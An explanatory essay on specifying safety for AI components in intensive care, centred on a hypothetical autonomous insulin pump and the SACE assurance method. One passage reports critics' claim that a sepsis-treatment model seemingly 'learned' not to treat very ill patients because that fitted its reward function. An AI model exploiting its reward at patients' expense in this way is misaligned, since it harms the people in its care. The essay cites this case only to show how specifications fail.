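# Safety Specification for Complex Adaptive Sociotechnical Systems with AI Components

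## What a safety specification is and why a hospital is hard to specify

A safety specification states in writing where a system may operate, which situations it must handle and what limits its behaviour must stay within. Engineers normally write it before they build a machine that could hurt someone, then check the finished machine against it. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) cites the ISO vocabulary for systems and software engineering, which calls a specification "a definitive description of a system", detailed enough for people to develop or validate the system from it. The paper adds that the main ways of showing that an autonomous system is trustworthy, including mathematical proof, monitoring and testing, all depend on having a specification.

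A safety specification is hard to write for a hospital, and artificial intelligence (AI) makes it harder. The SAM project (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems) brought together a human factors consultancy, NHS Digital and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital, with funding from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. Its guidance page, the University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, explains that traditional design approaches need precise specifications of the operating environment, the operational scenarios and the safety requirements that limit what an AI system does. Clinical care is hard to specify this precisely because many actors and technologies interact, often "in ways that can be very dynamic", and respond to whatever the situation at the bedside requires.

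Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that most conventional engineering processes are built on the assumption that requirements are fixed and that engineers can write them all down before a system goes into operation. They add that medical experts have historically not codified what they know, which makes it difficult even to list the properties a diagnostic system should have.

### From hazard to safety case

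The conventional process works well for simple devices, such as a patient-controlled analgesia pump, which delivers an opioid painkiller into a vein when the patient presses a button. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) lists over-infusion and under-infusion among the pump's hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Too much opioid can stop a patient's breathing, and too little leaves the patient in pain.

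The engineer then asks how the hazard could arise. One route to over-infusion is free flow, in which the drug runs into the patient under gravity, uncontrolled by the pump. *How Safety Features Make or Break Infusion Pump Design* (Harvey and Frearson, 2019) concentrates on preventing free flow and detecting blockages and air in the line. The engineer uses the hazard to derive a safety requirement, a statement of what the system must or must not do to keep the hazard's risk acceptable. For free flow, the requirement might be that the line shall close whenever anyone removes the tubing from the pump. Engineers can gather evidence for that on a bench by pulling the tubing out many times and measuring how much fluid escapes.

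A safety case links hazards, requirements and evidence. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes it as an evidence-based justification for claims about a system's safety in a given function and across its operational context. Lin and colleagues published one for the painkiller pump in 2017. The operational context is hard to specify in a hospital because it includes people. Even for the painkiller pump, the engineer has to assume that the patient, not a helpful relative, presses the button.

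### Complex adaptive and sociotechnical systems

The term "complex adaptive system" comes from complexity science. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (2006) defined them as systems with many components "that adapt or learn as they interact", and warned that some of the most powerful mathematical tools are of limited help in understanding how they develop. In an earlier abstract for the Santa Fe Institute, Holland gave economies, ecosystems and immune systems as examples and called them all "social" systems at heart. The behaviour of the whole system emerges from interactions among its parts, so nobody can predict it from the parts alone.

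*The challenge of complexity in health care* (Plsek and Greenhalgh, BMJ, 2001) defines a complex adaptive system as a collection of agents who are free to act in ways that others cannot wholly predict, and where what one agent does "changes the context for other agents". Two of the properties it lists make such a system hard to specify. Its boundaries are fuzzy, because people belong to several systems at once and membership changes, so an engineer cannot draw a firm line around what needs describing. Its detailed behaviour is also unpredictable over time, and Plsek and Greenhalgh think the only way to know exactly what it will do is to observe it. They exempt some clinical work, such as a routine operation, where the surgical team agrees on what it has to do and its members can fall into set roles almost mechanically. They judge that few situations in modern health care are like that, but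 they offer no count.

*Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from intensive care. The protocol requires a prescription before anyone administers a drug, but nurses sometimes gave the drug first and asked the doctor for the prescription afterwards. This depended on how risky they thought the drug was, how urgently the patient needed it, whether a doctor was available and how their own work was going. So a doctor who is busy with one patient can change what a nurse does for another. The nurse's decision in turn adds to the doctor's work, and until the doctor writes the prescription, the record omits a drug the patient has already received. Both respond sensibly to each other, but separate descriptions of their jobs would not contain this sequence. The example comes from an analysis with a team of three clinicians,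 which is enough to show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

A hospital is also a sociotechnical system, one whose results depend on people, organisations and technology working together. The term overlaps with "complex adaptive", but it describes what the system consists of rather than how it behaves. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, treat an AI system as one element of a work system that also contains people, tasks, other tools, the organisation and its surroundings. Developers often leave out the other elements. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 demonstration projects that the York programme had supported, in fields from farming to space, and found only one, on AI in the Welsh ambulance service, that applied a method for understanding the wider work system. That count seems too strict, and should perhaps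 be two, since SAM was also among the 22 and took the clinical system as its subject.

### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they write in its specification. Every engineering project has some gap, and engineers narrow it by reviewing requirements and running field tests. Burton and colleagues give three root causes that make the gap much wider for autonomous systems and also blur moral responsibility and legal liability when something goes wrong.

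- **An unpredictable domain.** Nobody can describe the surroundings fully at design time, because they are too intricate at any one moment and because they keep changing.
- **An unpredictable system.** The computation is itself complex, the machine has only a partial picture of its surroundings, and its behaviour may change through use.
- **Decisions transferred to the machine.** These include decisions that used to call for human interpretation and ethical judgement. The people who remain have a new job, supervising instead of doing, and that job needs specifying too.

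Their clinical case is AI Clinician, a research system that advises intensive care doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It covers only two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). For each four-hour window, the software uses 48 variables to sort the patient into one of 750 states, then recommends either no dose or one of four dose ranges for each treatment.

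All three causes show up even in this narrow task. Doctors disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors, new treatments and new bacteria appear, and the bedside nurse has some say over what the patient actually receives. The model is "memoryless", meaning that it uses the patient's present state but not the history. It also has only the data that staff have entered in the electronic record, whereas a doctor can examine the patient. The decision formally stays with the doctor, but a busy doctor may come to accept the recommendation without forming an independent opinion, in which case the system is effectively making the decision.

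Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning moves the difficulty of specification rather than removing it. Because a model learns from examples, engineers no longer have to derive a full specification of the intended behaviour, but they do have to show that the learned behaviour meets an intention that nobody has fully written down. The remedies that Burton and colleagues found in use all restrict the system. AI Clinician has fewer inputs than a doctor, a simplified model of how doctors decide, and a human with the final say. Each restriction makes the system easier to specify but gives up some of the benefit it was built to provide.

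### Wrong, incomplete and out of date

A specification is wrong when a system can satisfy it and still do something nobody wants. Sujan and colleagues cite critics of a sepsis study who argued that the software had seemingly "learned" not to treat very ill patients. That strategy fitted the reward function, the numerical score the software is trained to increase, but it would hardly be acceptable on a ward.

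An incomplete specification leaves out something that matters, even if everything in it is true. In *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2019) give the example of a clinician who gives a drug without documenting it. An infusion pump without that information would carry on as though the patient had never received the drug, which they warn could be catastrophic. AI Clinician has a similar omission. Some of a patient's fluid losses are missing from the electronic record, and Burton and colleagues note that the software may suggest more fluid when a clinician could see that the patient already has too much.

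A specification that was once adequate can become outdated as conditions change. New drugs and new infections change what counts as good sepsis care. People also change their behaviour, sometimes in response to the system itself, so putting a system into service can make its own specification outdated. Burton and colleagues expect other road users to behave differently once highly automated cars are on the road, and nurses who have come to trust a pump may watch it less closely than its designers assumed.

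These faults call for different remedies. Testing a machine against its specification will catch a machine that departs from the document, but not a fault in the document itself, because the test writers take their pass criteria from it. A clinician may well spot a wrong rule on reading it. Omissions are harder to see on paper and are more likely to surface when someone compares the document with a working ward. Ageing happens after approval, so only continued checking will catch it.

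Much of what a specification omits is the difference between work-as-imagined, work as rules and designers describe it, and work-as-done, work as people carry it out. The terms come from resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how organisations cope with disturbance. In the prescription example, the protocol is work-as-imagined and giving the drug first is work-as-done. Resilience engineers call such everyday adjustments performance variability and regard them as an asset, because staff use them to get through conflicting demands, shortages and busy periods. Sujan and colleagues think that a pump with the written procedure built rigidly into it could disrupt existing workflows and make new workarounds necessary. However, Plsek and Greenhalgh remark that adaptation can be for better or for worse, depending on whose point of view one takes.

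### The autonomous insulin pump

The SAM project worked through these difficulties with one example, an autonomous pump that gives insulin to a patient in intensive care. The motive was medication error. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate of 237 million errors a year in England, with over 700 deaths, and intravenous drugs are particularly prone to them. According to *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022), the project chose insulin because people without clinical training understand blood sugar and the clinical protocol is reasonably straightforward. Insulin is therefore a fairly easy test case, and if it proves hard to specify, many other drugs will probably be harder.

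The patient in the scenario is 68, has type 2 diabetes and has developed sepsis from pneumonia. Sujan and colleagues describe the treatment in three forms.

| Form | Checks on patient, nurse, prescription and syringe | Starting the infusion | Changing the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | By hand, about 70 pieces of information | The nurse enters the programme and limits, then presses a button | The nurse reviews blood sugar results and adjusts the rate by the protocol |
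| Automated | By barcode | The pump programmes itself and selects the limits, with no final human confirmation | The pump runs a pre-programmed protocol and calls the nurse if known facts about the patient make it likely to be ineffective |
| Autonomous | By barcode | As in the automated form, but the system also selects the best-fitting protocol | The pump adapts the rate to the patient within pre-set limits |

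The autonomous pump continuously measures blood sugar through a sampling device in a central vein and controls the insulin flow rate. It can change that rate before blood sugar goes out of range. Information about anything else that affects the dose, such as another drug, has to come from the hospital's information system or a person.

The intensive care unit in the study had 16 beds, about 35 medical staff, 100 nurses and 80 support staff, and cared for 1,300 patients a year. Intensive care patients can receive between six and twelve infusions at once, so the insulin pump would be one of several devices in use. A doctor prescribes the insulin, a nurse loads the syringe and supervises the pump, and clinicians remain in overall charge. If the pump can no longer control the patient's blood sugar, it must return the task to them, a transfer called a handover. The timing of a handover is hard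 to specify because an early alarm may prove unnecessary and a late one leaves little time to act.

The project graded the pump's independence on a scale adapted from the one the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for cars, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). Current smart pumps, which automate checks such as drug and patient identification, are at level 2. The autonomous insulin pump is at level 5, although it still works within programmed limits and under a clinician's supervision, which most people would not expect of a fully automated car.

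The pump is a study scenario, not a product in use. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a study of the clinical system rather than the technology. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, March 2026) still treats AI in smart pumps as theoretical. It puts the share of US hospitals that have linked their pumps to electronic health records at 9% to 15%, and an autonomous pump would need such a link. Automated insulin delivery does exist. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reviews trials in people with type 1 and type 2 diabetes, in which the software works within safety boundaries that clinicians define. A patient with sepsis and a dozen infusions differs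 from these cases, and even manual insulin infusion varies in practice. Nurses who answered the survey in *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units* reported different thresholds for starting insulin and different ways of measuring blood sugar.

### Five answers

In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) warn that growing complexity is "outstripping our engineering methods". Engineers and safety researchers have responded in five main ways.

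- **Specify the context more carefully.** Engineers can describe the operating context in detail and derive the requirements from it, as in SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), which Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* presents as the first detailed process for creating a safety case for autonomous systems.
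- **Constrain the whole system.** Analysts can place safety constraints on interactions across the hospital, binding staff and organisations as well as the machine.
- **Design for human adaptation.** Designers can leave staff room to adjust, since heavy standardisation for the sake of AI would make intensive care work more rigid, a danger that *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* describes.
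- **Ask the people involved.** Developers can draw requirements from staff, patients and other stakeholders through interviews and simulation, which the SAM guidance recommends while denying that it suffices alone.
- **Revise the specification in use.** Manufacturers and hospitals can keep amending the document after deployment, as Burton and colleagues expect them to have to do, and can add operation-time controls to those set at the design stage.

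## Defining the operating context and deriving safety requirements from it

Engineers can show that a machine is safe only for a stated use in stated surroundings. Few people in the field dispute this, and it is the basis for starting with the operating context. Osborne and Hawkins argue in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that this is true of every system but matters more for autonomous ones. The operator of an ordinary machine can notice and react to something the written context left out, so the gap often does no harm, but an autonomous machine may have nobody watching when that happens.

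Their example is an airport shuttle whose forward lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, stops working. An analyst cannot tell how dangerous the fault is without knowing what the shuttle is doing, what it may meet and what the weather is like. The same is true of a fault in the insulin pump system. Ten minutes without a blood sugar reading may be trivial if the patient's level has been steady all night, but could be dangerous just after someone has stopped the patient's tube feed, because the insulin keeps working after the sugar supply ends.

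The approach has had successes. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) cites the Docklands Light Railway in London, an autonomous system with a good safety record. Physical barriers keep people off the tracks, and signals control the other trains. But the railway's builders could change the surroundings to suit the specification, and there is much less scope for that in an intensive care unit.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest method of this kind. Version 1.1 appeared in July 2026, and most of the changes since the first issue in 2022 concern verification. SACE has eight stages, each with a template for the matching part of the safety case. It runs alongside a conventional safety process, which still deals with ordinary hazards such as free flow in a pump. Several of its examples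 feature an autonomous insulin pump, but each shows only a fragment of the analysis, such as an interaction or a requirement.

### Capabilities, domain and scenarios

The engineer first lists what the machine does by itself. For the pump, this includes everything from measuring blood sugar to changing the flow rate, but not treating a patient whose blood sugar has already dropped too low. Where a person monitors the machine and may step in, as the nurse does here, Hawkins and colleagues want the division of responsibility written down. Osborne and Hawkins group the capabilities under sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and add known limitations as the design develops. A sensor that drifts after two days in the vein would be one such limitation.

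The next step is the operational domain model (ODM), which describes the conditions in which the engineer claims the machine is safe. Osborne and Hawkins divide it into an operational part, covering times, durations and any prohibited zones, and a domain part, covering the environment and the objects in it. For the pump, the operational part might allow continuous use for up to seven days but forbid use while porters are moving the patient. The domain part would include the patient, other drugs, feeding, the central line, other devices, the link to patient records, and the doctors and nurses. Hawkins and colleagues also ask for encounters unrelated to the machine's task. For example, the pump's designers might easily forget that a physiotherapist could kink the line while turning the patient.

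Car makers call their version the operational design domain. Osborne and Hawkins found six definitions of it in the literature, and these differ in substance. One covers everything a car can be exposed to on the road, while another covers only some of the situations a human driver could handle. Some writers also let the domain limit how the vehicle behaves. Osborne and Hawkins object that limits on behaviour are safety requirements, which seems right, because an engineer who has already put the requirements into the context can no longer derive them from it. Osborne and Hawkins introduced the ODM partly to avoid this confusion and partly to cover every kind of autonomous machine.

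The US road safety agency, NHTSA, drew on more than 50 sources to build a taxonomy of driving conditions. This gives car engineers a ready-made set of headings to start from, but SACE has no equivalent for a hospital ward.

The pump's engineer also has to decide where to draw the boundary between the system and its environment. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, most developers of clinical AI have drawn this boundary narrowly. For instance, they treat a breast screening algorithm as a system that takes in mammograms and outputs a likelihood of cancer, and its performance tends to drop when a hospital with different patients adopts it. A narrow boundary around the pump would include a blood sugar reading and a flow rate. This would keep the ODM short but leave out the nurse, the doctor and the record, which supply the rest of the pump's information.

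Operating scenarios describe how events unfold within this domain. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish a scene, which is a snapshot, from a scenario, which links several scenes through actions and events. A scene might be a sleeping patient with the feed running and the nurse at the next bed. In a scenario that starts from this scene, the nurse disconnects the feed before a scan, the insulin keeps running, the patient's blood sugar starts to fall, and the record still shows the feed as running.

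The University of York's *1.1.3 Defining the operating environment* recommends drawing such scenarios from work-as-done, using methods such as hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into goals and sub-goals. It also recommends covering emergencies and maintenance as well as routine care, and including whatever else the staff are doing at the time. In SACE the engineer then splits each scenario into steps and marks the points where the machine needs information or must choose what to do. The engineer phrases each information need as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the feed running?"

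### How much detail to include

Suppose the pump's domain has 12 elements, among them feeding, steroid treatment, kidney function and the record link. If the engineer gives each element four possible values, there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 combinations, and an analyst who spent one minute on each would need almost 32 years. With two values each, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, which would take about 68 hours. Each combination describes only a single moment, and a scenario is a sequence of several.

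Too little detail is also dangerous. If "feeding" can only be on or off, the model can't represent a feed that stopped twenty minutes ago, when the insulin dose still matches food that is no longer arriving. Hawkins and colleagues give similar examples from robotics. A model that lists "doors" without their material doesn't distinguish the glass ones, which lidar may not detect, and a model that lists only "people" doesn't distinguish an adult from a small child.

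Osborne and Hawkins start with a coarse model and add detail only when safety analysis shows a need for it. The process is a spiral in which engineers take a design decision, update the context, analyse safety, and write or revise requirements before taking the next decision. Osborne and Hawkins rejected a full catalogue of every object, down to the colour of people's clothing, because it would lead to a machine built to recognise things that have no bearing on safety.

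The team tried the spiral on a robot that carries small packages around a university building. The first model contained little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, with stairways and toilets out of bounds. The first analysis produced a requirement to keep a safe distance from objects, and it suggested that some objects might be hard for the sensors to detect. After choosing the sensors, the team added three such objects to the model: a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container. They then tested the sensors in the laboratory under different light levels, angles and colour temperatures. No single sensor detected all three objects in all conditions. The robot needed both lidar and a point cloud (a three-dimensional map of measured points) in darkness, so the team made this a requirement.

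For the pump, if analysis showed that only feeding and the record link needed four values and the other ten elements could stay at two, the count would be 4² × 2¹⁰ = 16,384. That is four times the coarse model's count, whereas giving every element four values would multiply the coarse count by 4,096.

However, the spiral has a weakness in that it relies on the analysis to reveal missing detail. If a model treats feeding as either on or off, nothing in it would lead an analyst to ask about interruptions, so somebody has to know already that nurses interrupt feeds. A robotics team can inspect its building for furniture that might cause problems, but much of what would cause problems for the pump is habit, which is harder to spot. Osborne and Hawkins have tried the method on one robot, and they acknowledge that it needs further trials and that nobody has yet integrated it with ordinary safety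 engineering.

### Hazardous scenarios

SACE describes each hazardous scenario by what the machine is doing, the relevant state of the environment, and the decision the machine takes. In one of its examples, the pump is monitoring the patient's blood sugar, the level rises, and the pump keeps the infusion rate unchanged.

To find such a scenario, the engineer takes a decision point and lists the options, which for the pump are to increase, decrease, maintain or stop the infusion. The engineer then compares the actual trend in blood sugar with the machine's estimate of it. Each can be rising, steady or falling, so with four options there are 36 cases to check.

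| Actual blood sugar | Pump's belief | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Increase | Usually what the designers want |
| Rising | Rising | Maintain | Hazardous: blood sugar may reach an unsafe level |
| Rising | Steady | Maintain | Hazardous for the same reason |
| Rising | Falling | Decrease | Hazardous: blood sugar rises faster |
| Falling | Rising | Increase | Hazardous: blood sugar may drop dangerously low |

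The two rows in which the pump maintains the infusion rate as blood sugar rises describe the same hazardous scenario, although the pump has a false belief about the blood sugar level in only one of them. Hawkins and colleagues leave belief out of the definition of the scenario because a false belief is a possible cause of the failure. Engineers need the causes later, since a better sensor would help a pump with a false belief but not one that read the level correctly and selected the wrong action. Severity also depends on the surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues note that a patient whose pump cuts the infusion during a spike in blood sugar could die if other illnesses complicate matters or no clinician notices.

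Insulin takes time to work, so the hazardous scenario can't simply be reversed into a rule that the pump must increase the infusion whenever blood sugar rises. A pump that raised the rate ten minutes ago should often wait, because responding to every further rise would build up insulin and later drive blood sugar too low. The state of the environment therefore has to include more than "rising", for example "above 10 mmol/L and still rising 30 minutes after the last increase" (mmol/L, millimoles per litre, is the usual unit for blood sugar in Britain). SACE's form allows this detail, but its published example does not include it.

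Engineers then validate the list of hazardous scenarios. They can ask an independent expert to review it, or they can do further analysis, such as simulating different situations and decisions.

### The safe operating concept

In SACE, the requirements go into the safe operating concept, along with a definition of "sufficiently safe" and, if necessary, one or more reduced operating domains. The requirements apply to the machine as a whole and describe behaviour that someone could observe from outside it. A car, for example, must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Requirements on the car's own brakes come later, when engineers know more about the design.

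Hawkins and colleagues recommend sentence templates from Alistair Mavin's Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. Applied to the pump, they might produce these requirements:

| Template | Use | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Always (no keyword) | Holds at all times | The pump shall keep the flow rate within the limits programmed for the patient. |
| When | Responds to an event | When the pump predicts that it will lose control of blood sugar, the pump shall ask the nurse to take over. |
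| If … then | Handles an unwanted event | If the blood sugar sensor fails, then the pump shall alert the nurse within one minute. |
| While | Holds in a particular state | While the nurse has manual control, the pump shall not change the flow rate. |
| Where | Applies only to versions with a given feature | Where the pump has a barcode reader, the pump shall refuse a syringe that does not match the prescription. |

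Engineers can combine the keywords to describe more complicated conditions. Writers using the templates must state what triggers the behaviour and who has to do what, but they still need to define their terms. For example, "lose control of blood sugar" might mean a predicted level outside 4 to 12 mmol/L within the next half hour. Hawkins and colleagues suggest keeping such definitions in a project dictionary.

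Even a well-defined sentence can fail to express what people want. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's guide *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) describes a specification as a set of proxies for human intent. Its example is the seemingly unambiguous rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which fails when the signal is broken or a police officer waves the driver through. The syringe rule in the table has the same flaw, because in an emergency a doctor may order insulin verbally, leaving no written prescription for the syringe to match. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction* allows a manual override in this case, after which the system reminds the doctor to complete the electronic order.

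A reduced operating domain is a smaller version of the ODM that applies under certain conditions, often after a fault. In SACE's example, the pump loses its link to the central patient records. The designers may prevent the pump from changing the infusion rate until the link returns or a health professional acts, because without the records it may lack information about a new drug or a change in feeding.

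Freezing the rate creates its own hazard, because insulin keeps flowing at the old rate if blood sugar starts to fall. Letting the pump lower or stop the infusion, but not raise it, would probably be safer. Blood sugar might then climb too high, but that usually takes longer to do harm than a severe low, which can injure the brain quickly. A reduced domain therefore needs the same hazard analysis as the full one.

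The example also does not fit neatly into SACE's own categories. Hawkins and colleagues say that designers can shrink the domain, reduce the capability or do both. A car at emergency roadworks might drive itself more slowly, or keep its speed but only stay in lane. A pump that can no longer change its rate has lost a capability, so the nurse has to take over that work.

A reduced domain originally covered only faults in the vehicle. Osborne and Hawkins extended it to include conditions in the environment and combinations of the two. In their robot example, light of 11 lux or less (very dim) becomes unsafe if both the lamps and the infrared camera fail, because the robot is then effectively blind. The designers have to monitor the light level, the lamps and the camera, and also check that the robot slows down when it should. For the pump, a lost link may be tolerable if the patient's feed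 and drugs stay the same, but dangerous if someone changes them during the outage.

A lost link may also affect many pumps at once. Royal Free London's *Pumped to be world first* (2025) reports that installing 460 new pumps in intensive care at the Royal Free Hospital in London required a trust-wide software upgrade that affected every medical device linked to the patient record. If the record system went down in a 16-bed unit with an insulin pump at every bed, 16 pumps could alert nurses at the same moment, but a specification for a single pump would account for only one alert.

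### From the whole pump to its parts

Engineers next divide the requirements on the whole machine among its parts, one tier of the design at a time. Each new requirement has to preserve the intent of the one above it, and the engineers record the connection. Suppose the pump must cut the insulin within six minutes of blood sugar falling below 5 mmol/L. The engineers might allow the sensor four minutes between readings, the controller one minute to decide and the motor one minute to respond. If the only suitable sensor on the market takes a reading every five minutes, the total comes to seven. The engineers can speed up the other parts, find another sensor or act at a higher blood sugar level, but they have to trace whichever change they choose back to the original six-minute requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn that bought-in components often force such revisions, and they refer engineers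 to separate guidance called AMLAS for parts that use machine learning.

A pump that meets every requirement may still do something dangerous. Under SACE, engineers therefore examine the design at each tier for hazardous failures, using prompts such as "more", "less" and "other than". Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems. For example, if a glucose drip runs into the same vein as the pump's sampling device, glucose could contaminate the sample. The sensor would give a false but plausible reading of high blood sugar, and the pump would give insulin that the patient did not need. The engineers could add a second sensor, write a requirement to check suspicious readings or forbid that arrangement of lines. After changing the design, they repeat the analysis in case the change has introduced a new failure.

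Throughout the process, validation checks that the document describes the right behaviour, and verification checks that the machine matches the document. To validate the scenarios, Hawkins and colleagues suggest review by experienced people, simulations that help the reviewers picture the scenarios, and comparison with data from autonomous systems already in use. No such data exist for the pump. Records from manual infusions could show how patients' blood sugar changes, but they provide much less information about how nurses behave around a pump that adjusts itself.

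Engineers can verify the system by testing the real machine, simulating it, or formally proving properties of a model. Hawkins and colleagues advise caution with proofs and want tests as well. The plan must explain why the tests cover enough of the requirements, the operating domain and combinations of its conditions, the scenarios, and the rare but dangerous cases.

### Leaving the operating context

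A machine can leave its domain while still running autonomously. Suppose the pump's ODM excludes steroid treatment, which raises blood sugar, and a doctor starts the patient on a steroid. If the drug appears in the record an hour late, the pump will have run for that hour in conditions where no one has shown it to be safe.

Recognising the boundary is hard because the machine may be unable to sense what defines it. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses its automatic windscreen wipers to estimate how hard it is raining. The pump might infer that something has changed when blood sugar stops responding to insulin, but this sign comes late. Designers can leave a margin for such errors. For example, a drone that can safely fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit.

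A system can also switch repeatedly between states when conditions hover near a boundary. Under a cloudy sky, the light could keep crossing 11 lux, making a robot slow down and speed up each time. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which makes it harder to return to the normal state than to leave it. For example, a pump with an unreliable record link might stay in its reduced domain until the link has worked continuously for 15 minutes.

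SACE calls for a strategy that minimises risk outside the domain, and handing control to a person is one option. Most of the detail for the pump comes from the SAM project. In the University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, the project asks hospitals and developers to define two kinds of limit. The machine may cross a soft limit, which signals that a handover is coming, but it must never cross a hard limit.

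The distance between the limits has to give the nurse time to act. For falling blood sugar, a simple rule would be:

soft limit = hard limit + (rate of fall × time the nurse needs)

With a hard limit of 4 mmol/L, a fall of 0.05 mmol/L per minute and a nurse who needs 15 minutes to respond, the soft limit is 4.75 mmol/L. If blood sugar falls twice as fast, the soft limit is 5.5. If the nurse also needs twice as long, it is 7, which may well be a normal level for the patient, and the pump would then sound an alarm when nothing was wrong.

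Requirements that use the word "never" are also difficult to apply to outcomes the system doesn't fully control. An insulin pump can keep its flow rate below a set maximum, but it cannot guarantee that a patient's blood sugar will stay above 4 mmol/L. A hard limit on blood sugar therefore has to state what the pump must have done by the time blood sugar reaches that limit, such as stopping the insulin.

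SAM lists three ways for the machine to behave during the handover: carry on with its task, hold its output steady or return to the last output known to be safe. None of them suits every case. Carrying on means relying on a pump that has just predicted it will fail. Holding the rate may be acceptable while blood sugar is rising slowly, but not while it is falling, so the specification should probably treat rising and falling levels separately. SAM also calls for a limit on how long this state can last, and the specification must then cover what happens if no nurse has come by then.

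Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. Those drivers were already in the car, but a nurse taking over from an insulin pump may be with another patient. In the University of York example of such a handover, the nurse can look up why the pump raised the alert, how it has adjusted the insulin so far and where it predicts blood sugar will go, but reading this takes time. Hawkins and colleagues add that people who rarely take over lose the skill, and that an operator may override a machine that is behaving safely because its behaviour looks wrong.

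After the handover the machine enters a safe state. Under the University of York guidance, it can either switch off or stay in "hot standby", ready to take control back. For the pump, "off" has to be defined precisely, since it could mean that the software stops making decisions or that the insulin stops flowing. In standby the pump could keep measuring and predicting without changing the flow rate.

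SAM calls for criteria for resuming autonomous operation but leaves the hospital and the developer to set them. SACE adds the constraint that a machine under human control should never start operating autonomously while outside its domain. For example, the pump might resume only after the original problem has gone, blood sugar has stayed within range for an hour, staff have entered every drug they gave in the meantime, and the nurse has agreed. If staff forget to enter the drugs, the pump could restart using a record that is an hour out of date.

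### How many alarms are too many

Hawkins and colleagues specify that the alarms and warnings of a pump in a busy intensive care unit "shall not unnecessarily distract or disturb ICU nurses from their other tasks". The aim is sensible, but the wording does not meet their own criterion that requirements be clear and unambiguous. The term "unnecessarily" is undefined, and observing the pump alone would not show whether nurses were distracted.

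A measurable version might allow each pump one unnecessary alarm per 12-hour shift, and count an alarm as unnecessary if no clinician changes the treatment or the equipment within 15 minutes. This definition is easy to apply, but it would miscount some useful alarms, because a nurse may check the patient and rightly decide to wait. Clinicians could instead judge a sample of alarms afterwards, which would come closer to the intended meaning but take up staff time.

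The number causes more trouble than the definition. The insulin pump may be one of up to 12 at the bedside, and the others have alarms too. If every pump kept to the same limit, a nurse's share of unnecessary alarms in one shift would be:

| Pumps per patient | One patient per nurse | Two patients per nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 |

The insulin pump behaves the same way in all six cases, but the rate of unnecessary alarms the nurse hears ranges from one per shift to one every half hour. Ventilators and heart monitors would add more alarms.

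The nurse's response will also depend on how many of the alarms are real. If the pump loses control of blood sugar once in ten shifts and raises one unnecessary alarm per shift, only one alarm in eleven is real. A stricter limit of one unnecessary alarm in ten shifts would make it one in two. But to meet that limit, the pump might have to wait for clearer signs of trouble, which would leave the nurse less time to respond.

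The manufacturer therefore cannot choose the number alone. A better requirement might refer to a limit that each hospital sets for its own unit, and the ODM could state how many devices and nurses that limit assumes. But on a night with too few nurses, the pump would be outside its domain, and its normal response is to hand control to a nurse, when nurses are already short. The designers would need a reduced domain for short-staffed shifts, perhaps one in which the pump held back minor notices and kept blood sugar a little further from the danger levels.

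### The limits of SACE and its reply

SACE covers one autonomous system at a time, a limit that Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers have to consider how that system interacts with others, but SACE does not address the additional safety questions that arise when several autonomous systems work together. This omission is serious in intensive care. Adrenaline raises blood sugar, so an autonomous adrenaline pump could cause the insulin pump to increase its rate. When the adrenaline pump later cut its dose, the patient would be left with too much insulin, even though both pumps had met their specifications.

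The activities in SACE also take place before deployment. They should take later use into account, but monitoring in use is outside SACE's scope. SACE assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate how difficult that definition is with a UK Law Commission consultation on automated cars. The Commission offered three standards, none of which won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and safer than the average driver.

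For a hospital, the most important limit is that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open environment. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a city street and describe scenarios that fall within the domain but go unidentified as a safety risk. Careful work can reduce the number of these scenarios but not eliminate them. Hawkins and colleagues therefore say the machine must be robust and resilient enough to cope with events nobody anticipated.

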